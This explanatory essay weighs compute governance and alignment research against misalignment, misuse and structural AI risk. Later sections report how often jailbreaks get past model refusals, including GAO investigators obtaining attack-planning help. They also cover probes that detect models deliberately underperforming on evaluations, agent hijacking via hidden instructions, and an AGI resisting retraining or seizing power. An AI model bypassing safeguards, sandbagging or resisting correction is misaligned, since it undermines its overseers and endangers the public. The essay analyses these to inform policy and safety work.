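*Compute policy* governs AI through chips and the data centres that house them. An agency can't delay a model unless it knows that someone is training it, and the most popular way to find out is to track the chips, since training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them. People worried about misalignment, misuse and structural risk all favour compute policy, but they want to use it for different purposes, some of which conflict.

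### Why chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the first full statement of the case for governing AI through compute. Besides compute, a developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but these are hard to control. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, whereas two people can't use the same chip's capacity at the same time.

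Computing power, or compute, has four properties that help a regulator. It is detectable, because large training runs need big buildings and a lot of electricity. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and it is easy to count. Finally, very few firms produce the chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC relied on.

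These properties are most useful for controlling how people make models. Someone who already has a trained model can run a copy on relatively few chips, and Sastry and colleagues concede that a regulator would struggle to find that person. They argue for controls on development partly because once a dangerous model is in circulation, it may be too late to control who runs it.

### One instrument, three designs

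| Main worry | What compute policy is for | What a regulator has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Flagging large training runs for testing, or halting them | How much compute a run uses |
| Misuse | Checking cloud customers and keeping chips from hostile actors | Who the customer is |
| Structural risk | Letting rivals verify a limit on pace, or spreading access | How much compute everyone has |

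A well-meaning developer can produce a misaligned model by accident, so a rule against misalignment should apply to every large training run, whoever the developer is. The EU's AI Act comes closest to this design. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, unless it can show that the presumption is wrong. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could fine providers from August 2026.

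The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to danger. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* calls compute a useful proxy for deciding which systems should face extra tests. A threshold for extra tests doesn't stop anyone from training a model, but a stricter version could build the limit into the hardware. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would carry out a very large run only if several parties approved it.

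For misuse, who ordered a run matters more than its size. For structural risk, rival governments need to know what each other are doing, because neither side will hold back if it suspects the other of cheating, as in the race between two developers. Governments can also pay for researchers and smaller countries to use chips, so that a few companies don't end up with all the capability.

### American export controls

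The most developed compute policy in force is American, and it mainly governs who gets the chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration never enforced.

Policy then loosened before it tightened again. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed it would refuse exporters a licence to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The buyer must screen remote users, an American laboratory must test samples from shipments, and China can receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers have.

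A Chinese company could still rent chips in another country. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), Singapore-based Megaspeed serves Chinese customers with chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and investigators suspect it of diverting chips to China.

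A US rule has covered rented chips since 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation), or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked data centres, and those that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

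The data centre has to find out who owns its customers, and the supplier has to keep records of those checks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping anything. The rule can also apply to chips that arrived years ago if the data centre starts using them for a restricted customer.

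The legal basis is less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to tell companies its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. The bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority, which suggests it doubted that it already had the power. A company that loses business because of the rule might well challenge it in court.

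Even if the rule survives, it does little about most outsider misuse, because it depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, not on what the customer intends to do. A gang in Ohio that rents a dozen chips to run a model that writes malware is well below the limit and isn't based in China. Stopping that gang would require identity checks on much smaller customers, which would also affect thousands of students and start-ups. The rule is better suited to keeping a hostile government from training a leading model.

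### Verifying a limit on everyone

A limit on the pace of AI would require much wider checks, which for now exist mainly as proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight of them. They assume an agreement that puts all compute above some threshold under monitoring, and divide enforcement into three jobs: making sure monitored data centres obey the agreement, tracking new chips into them, and finding hidden chips.

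Seven of the eight proposals would put inspectors in data centres. Inspectors could combine cameras with measurements of power use and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared computing job to see whether the result matched. If these checks left too much doubt, they could cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures make the first task technically feasible, but they leave aside political obstacles, such as that a country might not let foreign inspectors switch off its data centres.

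Tracking new chips is feasible because, as Sastry and colleagues argued, so few firms make them. Production depends on TSMC, ASML and the only three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre, and if that failed, governments could stop production at a handful of sites.

Finding hidden chips is harder. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate large data centres, and the ones it has identified hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are counted in the Chinese total and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. An intelligence service would probably do better, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and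 relied on public sources. But satellites reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, or 1% of a stock of a million chips.

### When the aims conflict

Restricting the supply of chips can keep them from hostile actors but also concentrate power in fewer hands. The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because someone might divert them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies with American headquarters from this requirement if certain reports are filed. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre with these chips therefore needs a US licence, while an American competitor in Malaysia may not. The exemption is reasonable if Malaysian companies are more likely to pass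 chips on to China, but it also favours the companies that already own much of the world's AI compute. That is a drawback for anyone who fears insider misuse by those companies or by the government that issues the licences.

Export controls may also worsen the rivalry that people concerned about structural risk want to calm. If China can't rely on American chips, it has more reason to build its own industry, and Sastry and colleagues list such decoupling among the risks of compute policy. If China succeeded, it would have a supply of chips from factories that foreign inspectors may never see, which would make verification much harder. But the controls might also make a slowdown easier for the United States to accept, which is part of Amodei's case for them. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how quickly China could replace the chips it has lost and whether the United States would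 negotiate over the controls as part of a deal.

Giving chips to more universities, companies and countries makes it harder for anyone to dominate AI, but it also increases the number of owners to check.

Chips that can be disabled remotely, which four of the eight verification proposals include, pose a similar problem. An off-switch could stop a dangerous training run, but a government that held it alone could also shut down a rival's hospitals and banks if they relied on the same chips. Requiring several countries to approve a shutdown would reduce that danger but make a quick shutdown less likely, which matters if a misaligned system is already spreading.

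### What if the same capability needs less compute?

The main weakness of compute policy is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the number needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations would take 10²⁵ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, after two years. If the number falls sixfold every year, it would take only 10²⁵ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²³. In both cases, the later model would be far below the EU's threshold.

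The table shows how this affects two other limits, assuming the chips do useful work at 40% of their top speed, which is fairly typical for large training runs.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after two years | H100s needed to train in a month | Training time at the US limit for rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 13 months |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 6 weeks |
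| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²³ | 270 | 11 days |

With no improvement, a hidden data centre that could train the model in a month would be about large enough for a satellite to find. With a threefold improvement, it would need only around 1 megawatt, and a government would have many more buildings to hide it in. A Chinese company renting as many chips abroad as it could without triggering the November rule could train the model in six weeks instead of thirteen months.

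In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. At those rates, the model that took 10²⁵ operations would take between 3.6 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²⁴ two years later. A threefold annual fall is therefore close to the central estimate, and a sixfold fall is slightly above the range.

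But the rate may have changed since 2023, and the study measured how well models predict text, not how well they can hack a network. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, including letting it use more compute while it answers. A count of training operations doesn't include the compute used to answer, so two models with the same count could differ a lot in what they can do.

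### Lower the threshold, or aim at the frontier?

A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure, and it can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the Commission would have to divide the threshold by nine every two years to keep covering that capability.

That is easy to write into law but gets steadily harder to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that limits tied to training compute will need continual adjustment and that tests of what models can do must eventually supplement them. It also cites a warning that lowering thresholds to stop attacks that use small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two jobs, because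 smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and leave fewer traces.

The other response is to leave small training runs unregulated and concentrate on frontier ones. More efficient training also helps the largest developers, who can combine it with far more chips than anyone else has. The most capable model of 2028 will therefore probably still come from a huge data centre, even if a much smaller one could reproduce the best model of 2026 by then. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale compute from controls in any case, partly to protect privacy.

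Compute controls aimed at frontier models work worst against misuse. A model that can help someone attack a power grid stays dangerous after better models appear. As training gets cheaper, more people can make such a model, and many won't need to, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Controls on large training runs can give defenders time to prepare, but anyone who prioritizes misuse shouldn't expect them to keep a capability out of reach permanently.

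The weakness matters less for misalignment, at least at first. A new and dangerous kind of misbehaviour will probably appear first in a frontier model, where a regulator can require tests. Developers of smaller models can then use any remedy researchers find. If researchers find none, every careless developer who can afford to build a model as capable as that one becomes a source of the same danger, and the threshold no longer covers them.

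For structural risk, whether a compute limit works depends on what the agreement is meant to achieve. Racing developers care about who is ahead, so a limit on the largest training runs can slow them down even while everyone else catches up. But an agreement to prevent a capability from ever existing has the same weakness as controls on misuse, because a single hidden data centre could break it. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set fixed caps on training, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and the lowest cap would require inspectors to find sites that draw about a megawatt.

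Such an agreement would be easier to enforce if it started early. If governments can track every new chip from the factory, inspectors only have to search for chips made before tracking began. Each year of delay adds to the chips they would have to find, while the number someone would need to hide to break the agreement gets smaller.

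## Whether alignment research still helps when the danger is misuse

A government can adapt compute policy to whichever class of risk worries it most, but technical alignment research is harder to adapt. Methods that make systems do what people want are clearly useful if the main danger is a system that acts against its developer. If people misusing AI are the main danger, those methods might do nothing, or might make those people more dangerous.

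Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make a detailed case that alignment can increase the danger. They discuss AGI, which they define as AI that is better than humans at virtually all mental work. They take seriously the risk that a misaligned AGI would seize power, since power is useful for almost any goal. But an AGI that obeyed a small group of people could let that group seize power instead. The argument has two premises:

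1. Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe with an AI system needs one that reliably does what they want.
2. Alignment methods make systems reliable in this way.

If both are true, alignment methods can make catastrophic misuse more likely while making an AI takeover less likely.

The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued that alignment increases the risk of misuse by definition, because a fully aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. They argue that the danger depends on whose goals the system shares, and that a system that gave weight to everyone's interests would not harm anyone on its operators' behalf. They therefore treat whether alignment increases the risk of misuse as an empirical question about particular alignment methods.

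*How to specify an alignment target*, a post on LessWrong, divides alignment into two tasks, getting an AI to adopt a chosen goal and choosing that goal. Most technical methods address only the first task, so whoever applies the method also chooses the goal.

### Fixed goals and changing orders

How a system responds when the people it serves change their minds also matters. Under *static alignment*, its goals match theirs now but stay the same if theirs change. Under *dynamic alignment*, its goals continue to match theirs, perhaps because its underlying goal is to do whatever they currently want.

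Suppose a government trains a system to run its tax office fairly, and a new leader later wants to use audits to ruin his opponents. A dynamically aligned system would start auditing them, while a statically aligned one would still have the goal of fair taxation, so the leader couldn't rely on it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider dynamic alignment more open to misuse. Taking over a country requires many steps, and the plotters need a system that keeps cooperating as their plans change. But static alignment can easily turn into misalignment. If the developer got the goals slightly wrong, or the goals no longer suit the circumstances, the system will pursue them anyway. *static vs dynamic alignment*, another LessWrong post, favours dynamic alignment because such a system would accept correction and adapt to people's changing preferences. This adaptability lowers the risk of misalignment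 but also makes the system more useful to people who want to misuse it.

Training current models to follow instructions is closer to dynamic alignment, since a model will argue for a policy today and against it tomorrow if the user asks. But they are also trained to refuse certain requests, which gives them limits that are supposed to hold whatever the user wants. This is a sensible compromise for preventing misuse by outsiders, because users get a flexible tool within limits the developer sets. It does much less to prevent misuse by insiders, because the developer can change those limits.

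### How much reliability does a misuser need?

The first premise is most convincing for a seizure of power. A dictator who wanted AI to replace his officials and soldiers would need it to carry out a huge number of orders over many years, including orders he hadn't thought of when he trained it. An AI that cooperated only some of the time would be little more useful to him than disloyal officers.

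Other catastrophes require less alignment, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that a partly aligned system might be enough for a single disastrous act. They describe a worst case in which partial alignment does little to prevent a takeover but makes the system useful to a murderer.

How reliable the system has to be also depends on how easily the user can check its work. Someone who wants code that breaks into a server can run the code and ask again if it fails, so a model that is usually wrong may still be useful. In the 2025 biology trial, the models often suggested the wrong materials, and the novices had no quick way to tell. Unreliability therefore probably hinders biological attackers more than cyber attackers. But the models' mistakes in the trial look like gaps in knowledge, so better alignment might not have corrected them.

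This is also a problem for the second premise, since alignment methods are an important source of reliability but not the only one. Without alignment training, a language model mostly continues whatever text it receives, which makes it hard to use for steady work. But companies would want to fix that even if nobody worried about an AI takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves note that companies have a financial incentive to align AI with its users, who will pay more for a useful system.

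If companies will develop these methods anyway, a foundation that funds more of the same research adds little to misuse risk and does little to reduce misalignment risk. The tradeoff between these two effects matters most for research that companies would not otherwise do.

### Training a system to refuse

Alignment research can help protect against misuse by outsiders, because developers also use alignment methods to train models to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses to help a user make a nerve agent is doing what its developer wants.

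Some legal scholars would align AI agents with the law as well. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that agents should refuse to take illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. Human agents already have this obligation, so an accountant can't excuse a fraud by saying that a client asked for it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) similarly recommends training agents to be loyal to their principal except where loyalty would require breaking the law.

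It isn't obvious why software would comply with the law. One could threaten to delete it or confiscate its assets, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes many difficulties with designing such sanctions. It considers agents that take an "internal point of view", meaning they treat the law as a reason for action in its own right and so would be disposed to comply even if nobody could punish them.

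An AI agent that obeys the law would seriously hinder an ordinary criminal. It would be less of an obstacle to a government that can rewrite the law, and it would diligently censor people where the law requires it. To resist a tyrant, the agent would need a standard for rejecting unjust laws, and somebody would have to choose that standard.

All these protections are vulnerable to an insider who retrains the system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a small amount of further training can overwrite the tendencies that earlier training produced.

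An AGI with a stable goal of preventing misuse might be very good at resisting retraining for a bad purpose. But many safety researchers want the opposite property, *corrigibility*, which means that people can correct the system or shut it down. A corrigible AGI may accept correction from someone who wants to misuse it, but an AGI that resists correction is the most dangerous kind of misaligned AGI if it is wrong about what counts as misuse.

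One compromise would be a system that refuses to take part in a catastrophe but doesn't resist being retrained or switched off. Most outsiders can't retrain a closed model, so the refusal would stop them. An insider could order the retraining, though colleagues might notice.

### What each method does

The table applies to a closed model, where outsiders can send requests but can't change the system.

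| Method | Effect on outsider misuse | Effect on insider misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Trains refusals, but makes the model more useful to anyone who gets past them | Insiders choose whose feedback counts |
| Constitutional training | Much the same | Insiders can rewrite the principles cheaply |
| Representation engineering | Could suppress harmful behaviour | Gives insiders finer control |
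| Robustness | Makes refusals harder to get around | Little protection, and can make censorship harder to evade |
| Interpretability | Can help detect misuse | Helps auditors, if insiders let them in |

In *learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. The developer usually trains a second model to predict those preferences, then trains the first to give answers that the second rates highly. The aim is typically a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Attackers exploit conflicts between these aims by wording a harmful request so that the model prioritizes being helpful over being harmless.

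Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model with little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even if it had not been taught to refuse. So whether this training method reduces misuse by outsiders depends on how well the refusals hold. The method does not by itself protect against misuse by insiders, because a company that wants a model to favour its chief executive can recruit people who prefer answers that do so.

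*Constitutional training* replaces most of the human ratings with a written set of principles, which an AI system uses to judge the answers. Changing a few sentences is much easier than collecting thousands of new ratings. The researchers who introduced the method in 2022 acknowledged that it also made "pernicious systems" easier to train, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note. Unlike ratings, written principles can be read by outsiders if the company publishes them, though outsiders still have to trust that the company trained the model on the published version.

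*Representation engineering* works on the model's internal activity. Researchers find a pattern that corresponds to something like honesty. Strengthening it while the model is running makes the model more honest, and weakening it makes the model less honest. A developer can use the technique, and so can a thief who has the weights, but someone who can only send requests can't. Of the five methods, this one fits the second premise best, because it gives its user direct control over how the system behaves.

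*The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024) argues that the better we align a model with our values, the easier we may make it for an adversary to misalign it. Representation engineering shows how this could happen. If a model distinguishes clearly between honest and dishonest answers, an attacker with access to its internals can more easily find that distinction and reverse it. The claim is less plausible for attackers who can only send requests, since some developers have made their models much harder to break from outside.

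*Robustness* research tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs. This includes preventing outsiders from taking over someone else's AI agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email it reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in tests by the security company Gray Swan, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

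Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think robustness is a good candidate for reducing the tradeoff, because it makes existing behaviour more stable without giving anyone a new way to choose it. They add that robustness could indirectly increase misalignment risk if the system's original goals were bad, since a perfectly robust system can't be redirected.

Interpretability may reveal something that a model's answers don't, though it doesn't change the model by itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of probes, classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. In small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read only the model's output and written reasoning did worse as tasks became harder. Both methods were less accurate on a larger model using tools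 for a more complex task.

Similar probes might help a developer notice dangerous requests that its filters miss, or help an auditor find a secret loyalty in a model. An insider could also use them, for instance to check that a model has become loyal to him. Representation engineering depends on reading a model's internal activity, so progress in interpretability will probably make models easier to manipulate as well as to inspect.

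### How well refusals and filters hold

Alignment research can reduce misuse by outsiders only if determined people can't easily get around the refusals it produces. Developers usually add filters too, so most tests measure the combined effect of refusals and filters.

The UK AI Security Institute tested systems released up to October 2025 and found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system. But finding one had become much harder in some cases. An expert needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from one leading system, and more than 7 hours with another released six months later. Progress was slower for other kinds of misuse and for open-weight models.

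How well a model resisted attacks seemed to depend mostly on how much effort its developer had put into defences. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. In one public competition, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

More recent tests also found large differences between developers. In 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, ran automated attacks on four leading models to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the team could find none for less than about $14,000 in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but found one for under $300 in each of the other two models. These estimates are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools, so they don't show how much a skilled attacker would have to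 spend.

FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use in their products. If so, the weaker models can be better defended without new research. A regulator could probably do more about misuse by outsiders by making the developers of those models adopt existing defences than a foundation could by funding better ones. But research still matters for the best-defended models, because FAR.AI showed only that they resist the attacks it tried.

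A public contest in November 2026 gives some idea of who can get past models' safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 people who sent 5.7 million messages to try to break 26 models. They succeeded on 2.8% of attempts, but only 1,179 people (26%) ever succeeded, averaging about 133 breaks each. Refusals and filters seem to stop many people completely and a minority hardly at all, although some of the people who failed may not have tried for long.

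Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) were in that minority. In spring 2026 they secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They asked two to help plan a bombing and the other two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators triggered safeguards on all four but still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They judged the resulting plans largely viable.

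GAO's investigation is good evidence that people can get past the chatbots' safeguards, but weaker evidence that doing so helps them much. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an internet search, and that GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful. OpenAI later reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, but GAO did not verify that result.

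### The same refusals in a censor's hands

Stronger refusals help if the developer chooses well what to refuse. Ball and Hackemann (2026), who are alignment researchers, argue in *Position* that researchers in their field are unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit". They worry mainly about governments and the companies that train the models.

The paper limits misuse to two fairly clear cases because people disagree about where free speech should end. One is using alignment methods to violate internationally recognised human rights, including access to information. The other is using them to serve the private interests of a few powerful people in ways that harm users who can't see or challenge the decision.

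A censor could intervene at three stages. Filtering the training data is the most expensive but has the deepest effect, because a model can't easily repeat what it never learned. Safety researchers are interested in filtering for the same reason. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that removing certain harmful data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving harmless ones. This would be especially valuable for open-weight models. But a government could use the same technique to keep a model from learning about a massacre.

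After initial training, a censor can use human feedback or written principles to teach the model what to avoid. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must refuse to answer, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Training a model to refuse these questions is technically almost the same as training it to refuse questions about nerve agents.

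A model is easiest to control once it is running, when developers can change its hidden instructions or filter its answers. Journalists from the Financial Times saw a Chinese model, Yi-large, replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with, and its political tone soon shifted, apparently because of new hidden instructions. Some of the changes also led Grok to praise Hitler, which suggests that this kind of control is hard to exercise precisely. Better alignment methods would presumably make it more precise.

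These are cases of actual misuse, whereas the argument about AGI is necessarily speculative. But they are much less severe than a global dictatorship, and it is unclear how much alignment methods contributed to them. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that governments can censor AI without alignment methods, for example by banning foreign models, as China has done. If these methods hadn't existed, people in China might have had fewer chatbots rather than less censored ones.

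The censorship cases weaken the argument that robustness research is harmless. When a censored model refuses to discuss a massacre, a jailbreak lets users get around the censor. Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that jailbreaks are therefore a safeguard for freedom, like the VPNs people use to get around internet censorship. A robustness method that stopped every jailbreak would block citizens trying to evade government censorship as well as terrorists seeking help with an attack.

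Ball and Hackemann still don't want alignment research to stop. Poorly aligned chatbots have already been linked to suicides, and without safeguards criminals and terrorists could use AI much more easily. They also expect misalignment to do more harm as AI systems act with less supervision, and consider secure alignment critical if AGI arrives. Instead of stopping the research, they would like outside audits, better tests for censorship and political bias, and enough competing models that people can switch away from a manipulated one. Competing models are less suited to preventing misuse by outsiders, because someone planning an attack can switch models too.

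### What the tradeoff does to the priority

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that the tradeoff is not enough reason to give up on alignment. Even if alignment methods always increased misuse risk, they could be worth using if they reduced takeover risk by more. In the invented table of effects, a unit of alignment research removed 30% of misalignment risk and 5% of the risk in each other class. Suppose it instead raises misuse risk by 10%.

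| Misalignment / misuse / structural share of total risk | Total risk removed if research lowers misuse risk by 5% | Total risk removed if research raises misuse risk by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 22.5% | 19.5% |
| 20 / 50 / 30 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 10% | 5.5% |

With a 20/50/30 split, the calculation is 0.2 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5%. The research still reduces total risk slightly, but access controls would reduce it by 16%. If the research raised misuse risk by more than 15%, it would do more harm than good. Someone who thinks 70% of the risk comes from misalignment can worry much less about this, because the research would have to more than double misuse risk before it did net harm.

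A funder can also choose alignment research that covers only robustness and monitoring. Suppose a unit spent on this removes 20% of misalignment risk, 15% of misuse risk and 5% of structural risk. With the 20/50/30 split, it removes 13% of the total, which is much better than 2.5% but still less than access controls achieve. With the 70/20/10 split, it removes 17.5%, compared with 19.5% for the broader research, so a funder mainly worried about misalignment should still prefer the broader research. These figures are also invented, but they show why two funders could reasonably choose different alignment projects even if they agreed on what each project would achieve.

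Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose a research programme called *worst-case AI safety*, which would look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone finer control over a system's behaviour. They consider AI control promising. It uses methods such as monitoring, which also helps against misuse, to limit the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned.

Ball and Hackemann also want technical papers on alignment to include a short assessment of whether the method would help someone misuse AI. This would take little effort, but it may not achieve much. They cite a review of the impact statements that researchers submitted to a leading AI conference in 2020, which found that most were superficial and focused on the benefits.

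If the main worry is outsiders misusing a model, work on robust refusals, monitoring and resistance to hijacking keeps most of its value. So does research on removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, because removal is one of the few protections that users might not be able to undo easily. Work that only makes a model follow its user's instructions more faithfully does little against misuse, and it makes the model more dangerous once its refusals fail.

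If insiders are the main worry, less alignment research remains useful. Robust refusals help only while the developer wants them, and representation engineering and corrigibility could help a plotter. The work most worth funding would be interpretability for outside auditors, tests for hidden loyalties, and ways to prove which principles a company trained its model on. All of these need someone with the authority to demand access, so the research would be more useful in a country that already had an audit law.

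## Whether alignment research still helps when the danger is structural

Alignment research can still help when the danger is structural, because regulators and rival developers need ways to tell what a system will do, and much of what they could use comes from this research. Making each system more faithful to its owner, however, looks like the wrong remedy, because the outcome can be bad for everyone even if every system does exactly what the right person wants. Some researchers think it could even hasten the harm.

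### One person and one system

The argument that alignment research doesn't help with structural danger starts from a classification in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Critch and Krueger (2020) treat the use of AI as delegation, and sort cases by how many people delegate to how many systems. In *single/single* delegation, one person relies on one system, while in *multi/multi* delegation, many people rely on many systems. A company or government counts as one person if it is united enough for a system to treat it that way.

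Most alignment research is about the single/single case, in which one AI system serves one person. Critch and Krueger call this the first and simplest problem to solve, but they don't expect the world to stay that simple for long. Once a powerful system reliably does what one person wants, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and other groups will try to build their own systems. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, which supports this last prediction.

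Many people would then have powerful systems that nobody had designed to work alongside each other. Critch and Krueger give the example of the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to competing firms' trading algorithms. The market recovered most of its losses within the hour, so the crash is a better example of algorithms surprising their owners than of lasting harm.

Optimists can reply that people will manage the interactions with laws and treaties, as governments did when they agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer. Critch and Krueger don't claim to know whether people will cope as well with AI. They argue for working on the multi/multi case early because a breakthrough in the single/single case could create the multi/multi problem almost at once. Single/single research would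 help scientists understand more complicated cases, but if companies used it to release systems for thousands of customers, nobody would have tested how those systems affect each other.

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gives another reason to think about society as a whole. Suppose people delegate a task to an AI system a million times, and each delegation could cause a catastrophe. To be even 55% sure of avoiding one, they would need each delegation to be about 99.99994% safe, because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. A developer that tests a system a thousand times and sees no problem has far too little evidence to show that it is this safe.

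### Why Critch scores some alignment research at 1 out of 10

Critch gives research on reliability one of his lowest scores, even though that calculation seems to support making AI much more reliable. He rated ten research areas on how much they help with *existential safety*, meaning the prevention of AI risks at least as serious as human extinction. He calls the scores "entirely subjective" and says he deferred to almost nobody in choosing them. The table shows eight of the ten areas, scored out of 10.

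| Research area | Simplest case it applies to | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (working out what people want) | One person, one system | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | One system | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training systems that interact) | Many systems | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Avoiding side effects | One person, one system | 4 | 5 | 4 |
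| Fairness | Many people, one system | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Many people, one system | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | One person, one system | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability (holding people responsible for a system's effects) | Many people, many systems | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The number of people and systems explains only part of this pattern. Accountability, which involves many of both, scores 8, but so does interpretability, which Critch lists under one person and one system. Research on training many systems together scores only 2.

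The scores are easier to understand given who Critch expects to use the results. Companies will pay for preference learning because it helps them make products people want and advertisements people click on, and they need robustness before they can sell anything. More research in these areas therefore mostly lets them release AI sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. Companies would use multi-agent training to run fleets of fast-moving machines. Interpretability and accountability can help people outside a company find out what it is doing and object.

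Critch was at least partly right about preference learning. It led to learning from human feedback, which is now a standard step in turning a language model into a product. The research sped up sales, but the same step also teaches models to refuse dangerous requests.

The scores also reflect Critch's view of which class of risk is largest. In a later reply to a reader, he wrote that the largest share of the existential risk he expects comes from problems other than a system being misaligned with its users or creators, and he accepted "structural risk" as a helpful name for these problems. Someone who feared misalignment more could agree with his claims about companies and still rate robustness higher, because they would worry more about companies doing slightly too little robustness research.

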